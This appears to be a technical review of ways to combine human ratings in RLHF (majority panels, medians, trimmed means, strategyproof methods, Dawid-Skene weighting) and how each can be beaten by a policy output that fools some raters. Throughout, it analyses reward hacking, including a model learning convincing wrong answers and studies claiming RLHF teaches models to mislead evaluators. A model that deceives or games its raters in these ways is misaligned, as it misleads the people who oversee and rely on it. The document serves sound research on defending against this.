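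A developer who stores the vote shares can decide later how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and the Copeland rule both need only the share of raters who prefer each output in each pair. If the developer keeps only the majority labels, they can't calculate the Borda count or see which votes were close.

### How panel size changes the exploit's chances

Raters who are fooled by an exploit can be a minority of all raters but a majority of a randomly drawn panel, and the chance of this depends on the panel's size. If an exploit fools a share s of all raters, the chance that it fools most of a panel of three independently drawn raters is 3s² − 2s³. For a panel of five, the chance is 10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵, where the terms are the probabilities of drawing exactly three, four and five susceptible raters.

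| Share of raters fooled | One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Eleven raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.00008 | under 0.0000001 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 |

Majority voting is very effective against an exploit that fools 2% of raters but does little against one that fools 40%. If an exploit fools a share s of raters, adding two raters to a large panel multiplies its chance of winning the vote by about 4s(1 − s), which is 0.64 when s is 20% and 0.96 when s is 40%. When s is above one half, larger panels make the exploit more likely to win.

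The table assumes that panel members are independent, but members recruited from the same place may not be. Suppose a developer draws each panel from one of two agencies, chosen at random, and 40% of the first agency's raters are susceptible but none of the second's are. Overall, 20% of raters are susceptible, as in the second row, but the exploit now wins 16% of votes by panels of five, up from 6%, because susceptible raters tend to be on the same panels.

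Taking the majority vote of five raters also removes most of a policy's incentive to make a weak exploit more persuasive, but it strengthens the incentive to improve one that already fools a large minority. With one rater, fooling another 1% of raters always raises the exploit's chance of winning by one percentage point. With five, the gain is about 0.01 points when the exploit fools 2% of raters, 0.77 points when it fools 20%, and 1.9 points when it fools half. Above about 24%, the gain is larger with five raters than with one.

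A policy can learn an exploit that has only a small chance of winning approval if no other output earns more reward. Suppose a panel of five approves or rejects each output by majority vote, and the reward is the probability of approval. On a question that the policy can't answer, it can either admit this or give a convincing wrong answer that fools 20% of raters. No panel approves the admission, so its expected reward is zero, while the wrong answer's is 0.058. Training then multiplies the ratio of wrong answers to admissions by 1.8 if β is 10, and by about 330 if β is 100.

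The result is different if the policy can also produce a sound answer that panels usually approve, because training will favor that answer for its much higher reward. A developer can get a similar effect on unanswerable questions by instructing raters to approve honest admissions. The result also depends heavily on how often the policy earns any reward. An exploit that fools 2% of raters wins the approval of a panel of five so rarely that training may never produce a success to reinforce. At 20%, it succeeds about once in 17 attempts. If one reply in a group succeeds and all the others score zero, a training method such as GRPO will reinforce the successful one.

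### When each comparison has only one label

A majority vote changes nothing when each comparison has only one label. Xiao and colleagues write that this is the usual situation, since a second label for every comparison would roughly double the cost of labelling. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many prominent deployments use majority labels, but these labels protect against an exploit only if several people have judged the same pair.

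Some widely used sources of comparisons don't meet that condition. Each item in HH-RLHF contains two responses and one recorded choice. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, each label comes from the user who wrote the prompt and judged which of two models' answers was better. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on these Chatbot Arena labels.

A large number of comparisons can also come from only a few people. Xiao and colleagues quote an OpenAI paper from 2022 in which each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons, all based on one person's judgement. If that person ranks an exploit first, it wins all eight of its comparisons.

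Xiao and colleagues also proved that if exactly one person labels each pair, ordinary training already satisfies Condorcet and pairwise majority consistency. This may help explain why RLHF works as well as it does despite the Borda result, and they call it largely a side effect of developers' limited budgets. But the majority on each pair is then one person's label, so the theorem guarantees only that the reward model follows the recorded labels. If fooled raters labelled the exploit's comparisons, the exploit is the Condorcet winner.

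Single labels can still provide some protection, because a reward model generalises across prompts. If it is trained on thousands of similar pairs, each labelled by a different person, and 20% of the labels favour the exploit, it can learn that such outputs usually lose. With only two kinds of output in the pool, the Bradley-Terry model would then score the sound answer 1.39 points higher. Majority labels from panels of five would double this gap to 2.79, but the same budget would cover only a fifth as many comparisons, and a reward model trained on fewer examples may generalise less well. Single labels also protect only if the exploits resemble one another closely enough for the model to group them.

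Finding the wrong labels afterwards is difficult. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) calculates how well anyone could do it from one label per comparison. If a label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed, and the true scores of the two outputs are known and differ by d, even the best possible guess about whether the label was reversed is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a gap of one point and 5% for a gap of three. To identify every reversed label among n comparisons, the gaps must be about as large as the natural logarithm of n. For a million comparisons, that is about 14 points, at which raters would almost never disagree.

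Luo and colleagues therefore aim to correct only the clearest errors. Their method builds on Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The new method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, lowers the weight when the label strongly conflicts with the trained model's predictions, and reverses the label if the weight reaches 0. In a fine-tuning test, the model's win rate did not fall as the share of deliberately flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

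This works as a partial substitute for a panel, because labels on similar comparisons can outweigh a wrong one. But the method starts from a model trained on all the labels, and its guarantee requires that model to point in the right direction. If susceptible raters labeled most of the examples of a rare exploit, the first model could learn to prefer it, and the method might then "correct" the labels of the raters who saw through it. It could likewise treat a sincere minority preference as an error.

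A developer who collects several labels per comparison but doesn't record who gave them can't tell whether the same raters are fooled each time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many different populations of raters can produce the same vote shares. If two exploits each get 20% of the vote, for example, the same fifth of raters may have fallen for both, or each may have fooled a different fifth. The developer can distinguish these cases only with a record of each rater's choices, and needs that record before giving less weight to raters who are often wrong.

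### When most raters are fooled

The last row of the panel table, where larger panels do worse, may describe some of the answers that Wen and colleagues studied. After RLHF, error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators who judged answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model, 76% for the general reward model and 90% for programming, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Suppose that every wrong answer was equally convincing and that evaluators judged independently. With the task-specific reward model, single evaluators went from accepting 41% of wrong answers to 65%, and a majority vote of five would have gone from 33% to 77%. The panel would therefore have accepted fewer wrong answers than a single evaluator before training, but more afterwards. In programming, single evaluators went from 30% to 48% and the panel would have gone from 16% to 46%, losing nearly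 all of its advantage. A developer who used the majority labels from the task-specific case for another round of training would reinforce the errors and discard the dissenting votes that might have revealed them.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute those findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their result makes Wen and colleagues' figures a weak basis for estimating how often ordinary RLHF produces answers that fool most people.

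## Medians and trimmed means as a guard against manipulated ratings

The median and the trimmed mean use numerical ratings, unlike a majority vote, but still limit how far a few extreme ratings can move the result. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, have known for decades that under certain conditions a median also removes the incentive to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) builds an RLHF method on this property.

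### When honesty is a rater's best strategy

The model has k raters, each of whom compares n pairs of outputs. Every rater has a private reward function, which measures how much they value an output, and can answer honestly or as if they had a different reward function. A method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a policy they value more by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. The developer wants to maximise social welfare, which is the policy's average value to the raters.

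Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for raters with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses the policy with the highest average value, estimated cautiously, and MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off rater. In the example for Pessimistic Social Welfare, output a has 0.5 units of each of two features, while output b has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 values only the first feature and rater 2 only the second. If both are honest, output a wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75, and rater 1 gets 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported total for output a falls to 0.5, so output b wins and rater 1 gets 0.75. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF in a similar example.

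Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, one strategic rater can also reduce welfare to almost nothing. In the proof, the rater exaggerates how much they value a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten raters each give accuracy a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about a slogan. One output is accurate, and the other contains a trace of the slogan and a lot of irrelevant formatting. If the eleventh rater claims to give the formatting a weight of 10, that claim can outweigh the other ten raters combined, and the policy learns the second output, which is worthless to them. This attack requires one rater to claim a much larger weight than the others, so a developer could block it by scaling everyone's weights to the same total size, but the lie in the two-rater example would still work.

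Without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that if a voting rule can choose among three or more options and nobody can ever gain by lying, one voter decides every result. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite output, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the rest, and a compromise output is worth 0.99 to everyone. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, but a rule that always follows one rater picks that rater's favourite, with a total value of about 1. Choosing the rater to follow at random doesn't help, because every rater's favourite has about the same total value.

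### The median-based algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by restricting the problem. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the output, and that their comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), then works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons.
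2. Put a margin of error around each fit, wide enough to contain the rater's reported weights with high probability.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights per rater and take the median across raters separately for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest value under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

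The main assumption is that a policy can set each feature's average level independently, anywhere within that feature's range. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. Because only the median's sign matters, the algorithm amounts to a majority vote on each feature when the number of raters is odd and the weights are exact.

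Using the median means raters gain nothing by exaggerating. If a rater wants more of a feature but the median weight is negative, the rater's weight is already above the median, and raising it further doesn't change the median. Claiming to dislike the feature could only make the result worse for them. The method is therefore exactly strategyproof when the developer knows the weights that raters report.

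In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, and an estimate can have the wrong sign, which leaves a small incentive to lie. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater can gain at most a constant times κ√((d + log(k/δ))/n) by lying. κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the policy's possible behaviours poorly, and it has to account for every possible policy because a lying rater might steer training towards any of them. Halving this bound takes about four times as many comparisons.

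The independence assumption is hard to satisfy with language models, since a reply can't be both exhaustive and short. The proof also relies heavily on it. In the example with ten favourites and a compromise, choosing one output excludes the others, so a policy can't adjust them independently, and the impossibility result applies.

### What the algorithm gives up

If everyone is honest, the algorithm's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of two terms. The first is a constant times √(d·log(k/δ)/k). It arises because the algorithm uses a median while welfare is an average, and it shrinks as raters are added. The second is a constant times k√((d + log(k/δ))/n), multiplied by a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. It comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. A developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many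 comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term roughly constant. The factor of k remains even if all the raters want the same thing.

These guarantees may be too loose to help with a large model. With 4,000 features (d) and 1,000 comparisons per rater (n), √(d/n) is 2 before the constants. The developer would also have to record who made each comparison and collect enough comparisons from every rater to fit a separate reward function. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test the algorithm in experiments.

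The bound on the loss from using the median also needs a condition that the March 2025 version of the proof does not state. The proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the panel grows. This holds if the weights are spread evenly around their average, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose 40% of raters give a feature a weight of +3 and 60% give it −1. The average is +0.6, but on a large panel the median is −1. The algorithm will minimise the feature even though increasing it would raise welfare, and adding raters won't fix this.

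### Why another model finds the median untruthful

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reach the opposite conclusion about the median. In their model, raters report how likely it is that one response is better than another in each of T training rounds. After each round, the developer learns from customers' experience which response was better. A rater's payoff is the total weight their reports receive, and the median scheme gives weight only to the median report.

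Suppose three raters privately believe that the probability is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the third rater wants the result to be close to 0.9, honesty is the best choice. The median is 0.5, reporting 1 would leave it there, and reporting 0.4 would lower it. But if the third rater wants their own report to be chosen, reporting 0.4 is better than reporting 0.9, because 0.4 would become the median. Hao and Duan show that it is an equilibrium for everyone to report the same arbitrary number, even one that nobody believes, since anyone who departs from it loses their chance of being chosen.

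| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Hao and Duan |
|---|---|---|
| What raters want | A policy they value | Weight in the combined rating |
| When they report | Once, on a fixed set of comparisons | In every round |
| How success is measured | Average value to all raters | Accuracy compared with the best single rater |

Hao and Duan say that raters seek weight in order to move the result towards their own preferences. Under a median, gaining weight doesn't always serve that purpose, because the third rater in the example gains it by reporting a number further from their own belief. Kleine Buening and colleagues' assumption fits someone trying to steer the system, such as an activist, while Hao and Duan's seems to better fit a contractor who keeps their job by agreeing with the panel.

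Their second result is that the median's regret grows in proportion to T. Regret is the total squared error of the combined rating over all rounds, minus that of the most accurate rater. In the case they construct to prove this, one rater is always right, while the median has a squared error of at least 0.5 in every round. If the true answer is 1, for example, the median report is at most 0.29. Most of the panel must therefore be confidently wrong in every round, and the median would fail in the same way if every rater were sincere. The plain average has the same problem in a similar case.

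The linear loss is therefore a risk when only a small minority of the panel is right, which is the reverse of a panel with a few susceptible raters. To avoid this loss, Hao and Duan lower raters' weights according to their past errors, which makes honesty optimal in their model and brings the average regret per round towards zero. In simulations with up to 100 raters, the average regret under the mean and the median stayed above zero. However, Hao and Duan generated both the raters' preferences and the correct answers at random, so the simulations check the theory but offer little evidence about real raters.

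### Raters who are fooled and do not lie

Strategyproofness doesn't help with a fooled rater, who is already answering honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues' measure of social welfare also includes whatever value that rater sees in an output, so the policy with the highest welfare may be one that fools people.

The median limits the influence of wrong ratings whether they come from raters who lie or raters who were fooled, as long as fewer than half of the ratings are wrong. The median-based algorithm has the same protection on each feature when the weights are known exactly.

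But fooled raters can still change the result on a feature that divides the others. Suppose 35% of raters like a confident tone for its own sake and 45% dislike it because it hides uncertainty. The remaining 20% would also dislike it if they didn't mistake confidence for accuracy. Their mistake turns a 65% to 35% majority against the tone into a 55% to 45% majority for it, and the algorithm makes the policy as confident as possible.

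### How much to trim

A trimmed mean limits the influence of fooled raters only if the developer trims enough. Let ε be the share of raters who are fooled and τ the share of ratings removed from each end. If the fooled raters give the highest scores and τ is smaller than ε, they supply (ε − τ)/(1 − 2τ) of the remaining ratings. For example, if 20% of raters are fooled and the developer trims 10% from each end, the fooled raters supply 12.5% of the remaining ratings.

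Setting τ to the average share of susceptible raters is not enough, because the number of susceptible raters varies from panel to panel. If 20% of a large pool is susceptible and the developer draws panels of 20 at random, the average panel has four susceptible members, but about 37% of panels have more. Trimming seven ratings from each end would be enough for about 97% of panels, but it leaves only the middle six ratings, which is close to taking the median.

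Even a trim of the right size has a weakness. Suppose ten raters score an exploit out of 100. Eight see through it and give 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75. The other two are fooled, but would otherwise give 50 and 65. The developer drops the two lowest and two highest ratings, so the share trimmed from each end equals the share of raters who were fooled.

| Scores from the two susceptible raters | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
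|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 65 (not fooled) | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| 65 and 65 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| 75 and 75 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 100 and 100 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Inflating the two scores to 75, a rating that an unfooled rater also gave, raises the trimmed mean by five points. Inflating them to 100 doesn't raise it any further. At either level, trimming removes two high ratings along with the honest 40 and 45. Nothing offsets the loss of those two low ratings, so the average of the remaining ratings goes up.

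The plain mean rises by only 3.5 points when the two scores reach 75. A sound answer that scored 62 under every rule would score higher than this exploit under the mean but lower under the trimmed mean and the median. The median is even more sensitive to slight inflation, because it rises by five points when one rater goes from 50 to 65. Under the trimmed mean and the median, a policy gains little by greatly impressing susceptible raters, but it can gain a lot by making a bad output look slightly better than average.

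### Errors within the normal spread

How far moderate inflation can move the median depends on how much honest raters disagree. Suppose their ratings of an output follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the panel is very large. If 20% of the panel is fooled, the median can rise by at most 0.32σ, to the score that 62.5% of honest ratings fall below. If 40% is fooled, the limit is 0.97σ. When 20% is fooled and all the fooled raters give the same inflated score, the median moves more than the mean if that score is less than 1.6σ above the centre of the honest ratings. If fooled raters instead each add a fixed amount to their honest rating, the median moves no more than the mean.

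A standard argument in robust statistics shows that no other rule has a smaller worst-case error than the median. The same set of ratings can arise when the honest raters are centred 0.32σ below a certain score and the other 20% inflate, or when the honest raters are centred 0.32σ above it and the other 20% deflate. Any rule gives the same result in both cases, so in one of them it must miss the true centre by at least 0.32σ. The most harmful ratings here look like ordinary high ones, so screening for outliers doesn't remove them.

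The same problem arises in distributed learning, where many computers calculate updates to a shared model and a coordinator combines them, sometimes with a median or trimmed mean. Compromised computers can send updates that stay within the range of the honest ones but are all skewed in the same direction. The error in each round is small, but errors in a consistent direction can add up over many rounds. An exploit that always gets a slightly inflated rating likewise pushes the policy slightly in the same direction throughout training.

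Searching for highly rated outputs adds to the error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses a system that generates K outputs and keeps the one that a panel of AI judges scores highest on average. If the error in that average has bell-curve-like tails with variance v, the chosen output's score overstates its quality by an average of at most √(2v·log K), apart from any constant bias on the prompt. Going from 10 outputs to 1,000 raises this limit by about 73%.

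### Yes/no labels and medians taken feature by feature

Many ratings are only yes or no, and the median of such ratings on an odd-sized panel is the same as the majority vote. A trimmed mean differs from both the majority vote and the average. If a developer drops the four lowest and four highest labels from a panel of 20, an exploit that four raters approve scores 0, and one that six approve scores 0.17 instead of 0.3. A yes-or-no label cannot be moderately inflated.

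Taking a median separately for each feature causes a different problem, because the combined result may match nobody's view. Suppose a chatbot can add jokes, small talk and unsolicited advice to its replies. Each of three raters mildly likes two of these and strongly dislikes the third:

| | Jokes | Small talk | Advice | Value of adding all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
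| Rater B | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Rater C | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Median | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

The median weight is positive for every feature, so the chatbot adds all three, even though every rater would prefer a chatbot that added none. The plain mean would have avoided this, because the average weights are all −1/3. The developer could also ask each rater for one overall score and take the median, which would be −1. This would protect the raters here, but the strategyproofness proof would no longer apply because it reasons feature by feature.

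### Tests in language-model training

Researchers have tested medians in language-model training mainly on reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models and combined their scores by the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. They used the combined scores to train policies and to pick the best of several outputs, on tasks that included summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The groups gave better results than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately.

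Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make the reward models' scores comparable. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. Suppose three models add 0, 10 and 20 on one prompt, and their scores otherwise differ by only a few points. The median is then always the second model's score, so that model alone ranks the outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. A developer who fits a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons and takes the median of the scores would need a similar correction.

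Errors that all five models shared survived. Summarisation policies wrote summaries too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for quality, and the assistant overused stock answer formats. In the summary-quality and assistant tasks, the five models had also learned from the same human comparisons. If those comparisons had rewarded an exploit, all five could have learned to reward it, and their median would not have restored the judgement of the raters who saw through it. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from the judges' scores alone. Detecting it takes an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

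More recent work has tried other ways of combining AI judges. *EvoLM* (2026) compares five rules for turning the scores of five small judges into a training reward, including averaging and majority voting. Adding judges did not improve the training signal, probably because the judges used the scoring scale differently. The scoring criteria produced with averaging reached 37.9% on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 46.2% for the best rule. *Judging the Judges* (2026) starts from a plain mean, then weights judges by their confidence and drops cases where they disagree.

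*SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes taking the median or trimmed mean of values from AI annotators, which help set how strongly each comparison affects training. This would protect against an annotator that occasionally gives an extreme value. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, 2025) makes the training objective resistant to wrong labels, so it doesn't need several labels per comparison. The method flagged substantial noise in HH-RLHF, and removing the flagged labels improved the trained models. None of these experiments trained a language model on the median or trimmed mean of several people's ratings of the same output.

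## Dawid-Skene weighting when the most reliable raters are fooled

Majority votes, medians and trimmed means give careful and careless raters the same weight. A developer who records which rater gave each label can use the raters' track records instead. The standard way to do this when nobody knows the correct answers is the Dawid-Skene model. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from the problem of errors in patient records. The guide to Stan, a language for statistical modelling, describes their task as coding what doctors say about patients' histories.

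Agreement between raters makes it possible to estimate their error rates and the true labels together, even though measuring the raters seems to require correct answers and finding the correct answers seems to require good raters. Two raters with accuracies p and q and independent errors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If all three do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90%, 80% and 70% for A, B and C respectively.

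### The algorithm

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, give a version for yes-or-no labels that is close to the original. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if rater j approves output i and 0 if rater j rejects it. The unknowns are:

- αⱼ, the probability that rater j approves a good output (sensitivity)
- βⱼ, the probability that rater j rejects a bad output (specificity)
- π, the share of outputs that are good
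- μᵢ, the probability that output i is good, given its labels

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start by setting each μᵢ to the share of raters who approved output i.
2. Re-estimate the raters. Set αⱼ = Σμᵢyᵢⱼ / Σμᵢ and βⱼ = Σ(1 − μᵢ)(1 − yᵢⱼ) / Σ(1 − μᵢ), adding up over the outputs that rater j labelled. Set π to the average of the μᵢ.
3. Re-estimate the true labels. Let aᵢ be the product of αⱼ for every rater who approved output i and 1 − αⱼ for every rater who rejected it. Let bᵢ be the product of 1 − βⱼ for every approval and βⱼ for every rejection. Set μᵢ = πaᵢ / (πaᵢ + (1 − π)bᵢ).
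4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, a rater's sensitivity is the share of good outputs they approved, with each output weighted by its probability of being good. Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Statisticians call this alternation expectation-maximisation (EM), and Dawid and Skene described it as slow but sure. Each pass finds estimates under which the recorded labels are at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on a local maximum instead of the best solution overall.

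The starting point matters because reversing every true label in any solution gives another solution that fits equally well. The agreement rates above, for example, also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Starting from the vote steers the algorithm towards the solution in which most raters are usually right. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining the judgements of language models, makes the same assumption by starting from random accuracies between 0.5 and 1.

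How accurate the raters must be depends on how many there are. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) analyses a one-pass method that treats the majority vote as correct, measures each rater's agreement with it, and uses those measurements to weight a second vote. Its guarantee requires an average accuracy of about 57% when 100 raters label every item, but about 94% when only five do.

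With more than two labels, the model needs a table of probabilities for each rater, with one entry for each pairing of a true label with a reported one. Li and Yu (2014) point out in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that a table for L labels has L(L − 1) free entries and often overfits small datasets. They also describe a simpler model with one accuracy per rater, which is enough for the examples below.

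### Weights as log-odds

Suppose rater j is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, so αⱼ = βⱼ = p. In step 3, an approval from this rater multiplies the odds that the output is good by p/(1 − p), and a rejection divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the rater's vote has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.41 at 60%, 1.10 at 75% and 2.94 at 95%. Below 50% it is negative, so the rater's approval counts against an output.

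Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with proving that no rule makes fewer mistakes than the weighted vote if the raters' accuracies are known, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. For any pattern of votes, the weighted vote picks the answer under which that pattern is more probable, and no rule can do better on any pattern.

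In the earlier panel of five, raters 1, 2 and 3 chose the sound answer and raters 4 and 5 chose the exploit. If the algorithm has estimated from past comparisons that the first three raters have an accuracy of 0.75 and the two fooled raters 0.95, then raters 4 and 5 contribute odds of 19 × 19 = 361 in favour of the exploit, and the others contribute odds of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 against it. With even prior odds, the algorithm gives the exploit a probability of 361/388, or about 0.93, of being the better output, although it lost the vote by three to two.

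The outcome depends on how steeply the weights rise with accuracy:

| Weight of each vote | For the exploit | For the sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy, p | 1.90 | 2.25 |
| Twice the accuracy minus one, 2p − 1 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 5.89 | 3.30 |

*Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* uses the third formula in its one-pass method. The exploit succeeds under both that formula and log-odds weighting, because both give almost no weight to a rater whose accuracy is near 50%. Weighting by accuracy alone, by contrast, gives a rater who guesses at random half the weight of a perfect rater.

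### When the fooled raters already have low scores

Weighting works as intended when the raters fooled by the exploit also make more mistakes elsewhere. If raters 4 and 5 had estimated accuracies of 0.6, the odds would be 2.25 to 27, and the exploit's probability would be about 0.08. A majority vote also gets that case right, but weighting can give the right answer even when most of the panel is fooled. Suppose an exploit fools three raters with accuracies of 0.6 but not two raters with accuracies of 0.9. The exploit wins the vote three to two, but its probability under the model is only 0.04.

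Raykar and colleagues tested a similar case with simulated radiologists and real mammogram data, with correct answers established by biopsy. Two experts had sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80, and three novices had sensitivities between 0.55 and 0.60. They scored the estimated labels by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless region. The EM method reached 0.991, compared with 0.962 for the majority vote. With one expert and seven novices, the gap was wider, with 0.967 for EM and 0.872 for the majority vote.

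The researchers generated these simulated radiologists' labels from the model, so the labels satisfied its assumptions. The methods differed less with real radiologists. On breast scans that four radiologists had read, the EM method's labels scored 0.944 and the majority vote's scored 0.937.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

The 93% for the exploit follows from assuming that each rater's accuracy is the same on every comparison and that all errors are independent. Under those assumptions, the other three raters would outvote raters 4 and 5 on about 15 of every 1,000 comparisons, and raters 4 and 5 would be right on 14 of them. Weighting would reduce the panel's error rate from 3.0% under a majority vote to 1.7%. Exploits add comparisons with the same split, but on these the two reliable raters are always wrong. Once such exploits make up more than about 1.3% of comparisons, the pair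 is wrong more often than right when outvoted.

A rater's accuracy is an average over many kinds of output, and that average is misleading for exploits. For example, raters who check whether an answer cites sources judge ordinary answers well, since careful answers usually cite sources, and so they earn high scores. But an answer with well-formatted, invented citations will fool these raters in particular, while a less diligent rater who never looks at citations may dislike it for some other reason. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in medicine, where some radiologists are better at finding certain kinds of lesion because of their training.

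The independence assumption also fails. The citations fool both diligent raters for the same reason, but the model multiplies their odds as if they had judged independently. If raters 4 and 5 always made the same mistakes, the second approval would add no information. The odds would be 19 to 27 and the exploit's probability 0.41, so the sound answer would win. The correct calculation favours the sound answer whenever rater 5 falls for more than about two-thirds of the bad outputs that fool rater 4.

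Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption in their analysis, apart from knowing the raters' accuracies. Raykar and colleagues concede that the assumption isn't true in general, but their example is harmless. Almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, and agreement on easy cases like this makes the model overconfident about labels that are right anyway. The model can also become confident about wrong labels when raters make the same errors.

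They can also corrupt the accuracies themselves. Suppose the panel of five labels a very large number of comparisons. On 90% of them, raters 1, 2 and 3 are 75% accurate, raters 4 and 5 are 95% accurate, and all errors are independent. The other 10% contain an exploit that fools raters 4 and 5 every time and the rest never. The following table applies the algorithm to these comparisons, with one accuracy per rater and even prior odds:

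| | Estimated accuracy, raters 1–3 | Estimated accuracy, raters 4–5 | Probability that the exploit is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vote shares | – | – | 0.40 |
| Pass 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Pass 2 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Pass 3 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Pass 4 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Final | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| True values | 0.775 | 0.855 | 0 |

A majority vote would be right on every one of these exploits, and on its first pass the algorithm also favours the sound answer. But raters 4 and 5 agree with the panel so often on ordinary comparisons that their weights grow, and by the second pass they outweigh the other three on the exploits. The algorithm then counts each exploit as a success for the two raters it fooled and a failure for the three it didn't fool, which raises the fooled raters' relative weights and makes the next estimate worse.

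### Repairs and what they need

Researchers have extended the model in several ways, each of which needs data that a developer may not have. Li and Yu cite Bachrach and colleagues (2012) for a version that accounts for each item's difficulty. Such models commonly set the probability of a correct label to 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)), where a is the rater's ability and b is a positive number that is smaller for harder items. The rater's log-odds weight is then ab.

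Modelling difficulty this way makes the model less confident about hard items, but the exploit still has the higher probability. If b is 1 for an ordinary comparison, the log-odds in favour of the exploit are 2.59 × b, which is positive however hard the item is. Lowering b to 0.2 reduces the exploit's probability only from 0.93 to 0.63. Difficulty brings every rater closer to guessing, whereas an exploit makes particular raters reliably wrong. The developer also has to estimate b for each item from that item's few labels.

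Modeling each rater's skill by topic addresses the problem more directly. Li and Yu describe work by Welinder and colleagues (2010) in which raters have different areas of expertise and items have features that represent their topics. If a developer knew that raters 4 and 5 were right only 20% of the time on answers with many citations, their approval would count against such an answer. But the topics must separate exploits from ordinary outputs, and categories as broad as "medicine" or "history" may not. Adding topics also leaves fewer labels for each one. A rater with 184 labels has only about 18 per topic if there are ten topics. If there are three possible labels, the model must estimate six error rates from those 18.

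Raykar and colleagues' full method uses the features to train a classifier while estimating the raters' accuracy, and it counts the classifier's prediction as evidence alongside the labels. In one test with the simulated radiologists, the estimated labels had an AUC of 0.972, compared with 0.921 when the labels were estimated first and the classifier was trained afterwards. For preference data, the reward model could take the classifier's place. It would help against an exploit that resembles known bad outputs, but it could hurt if the exploit resembles good ones, because its prediction would then support the fooled raters' labels.

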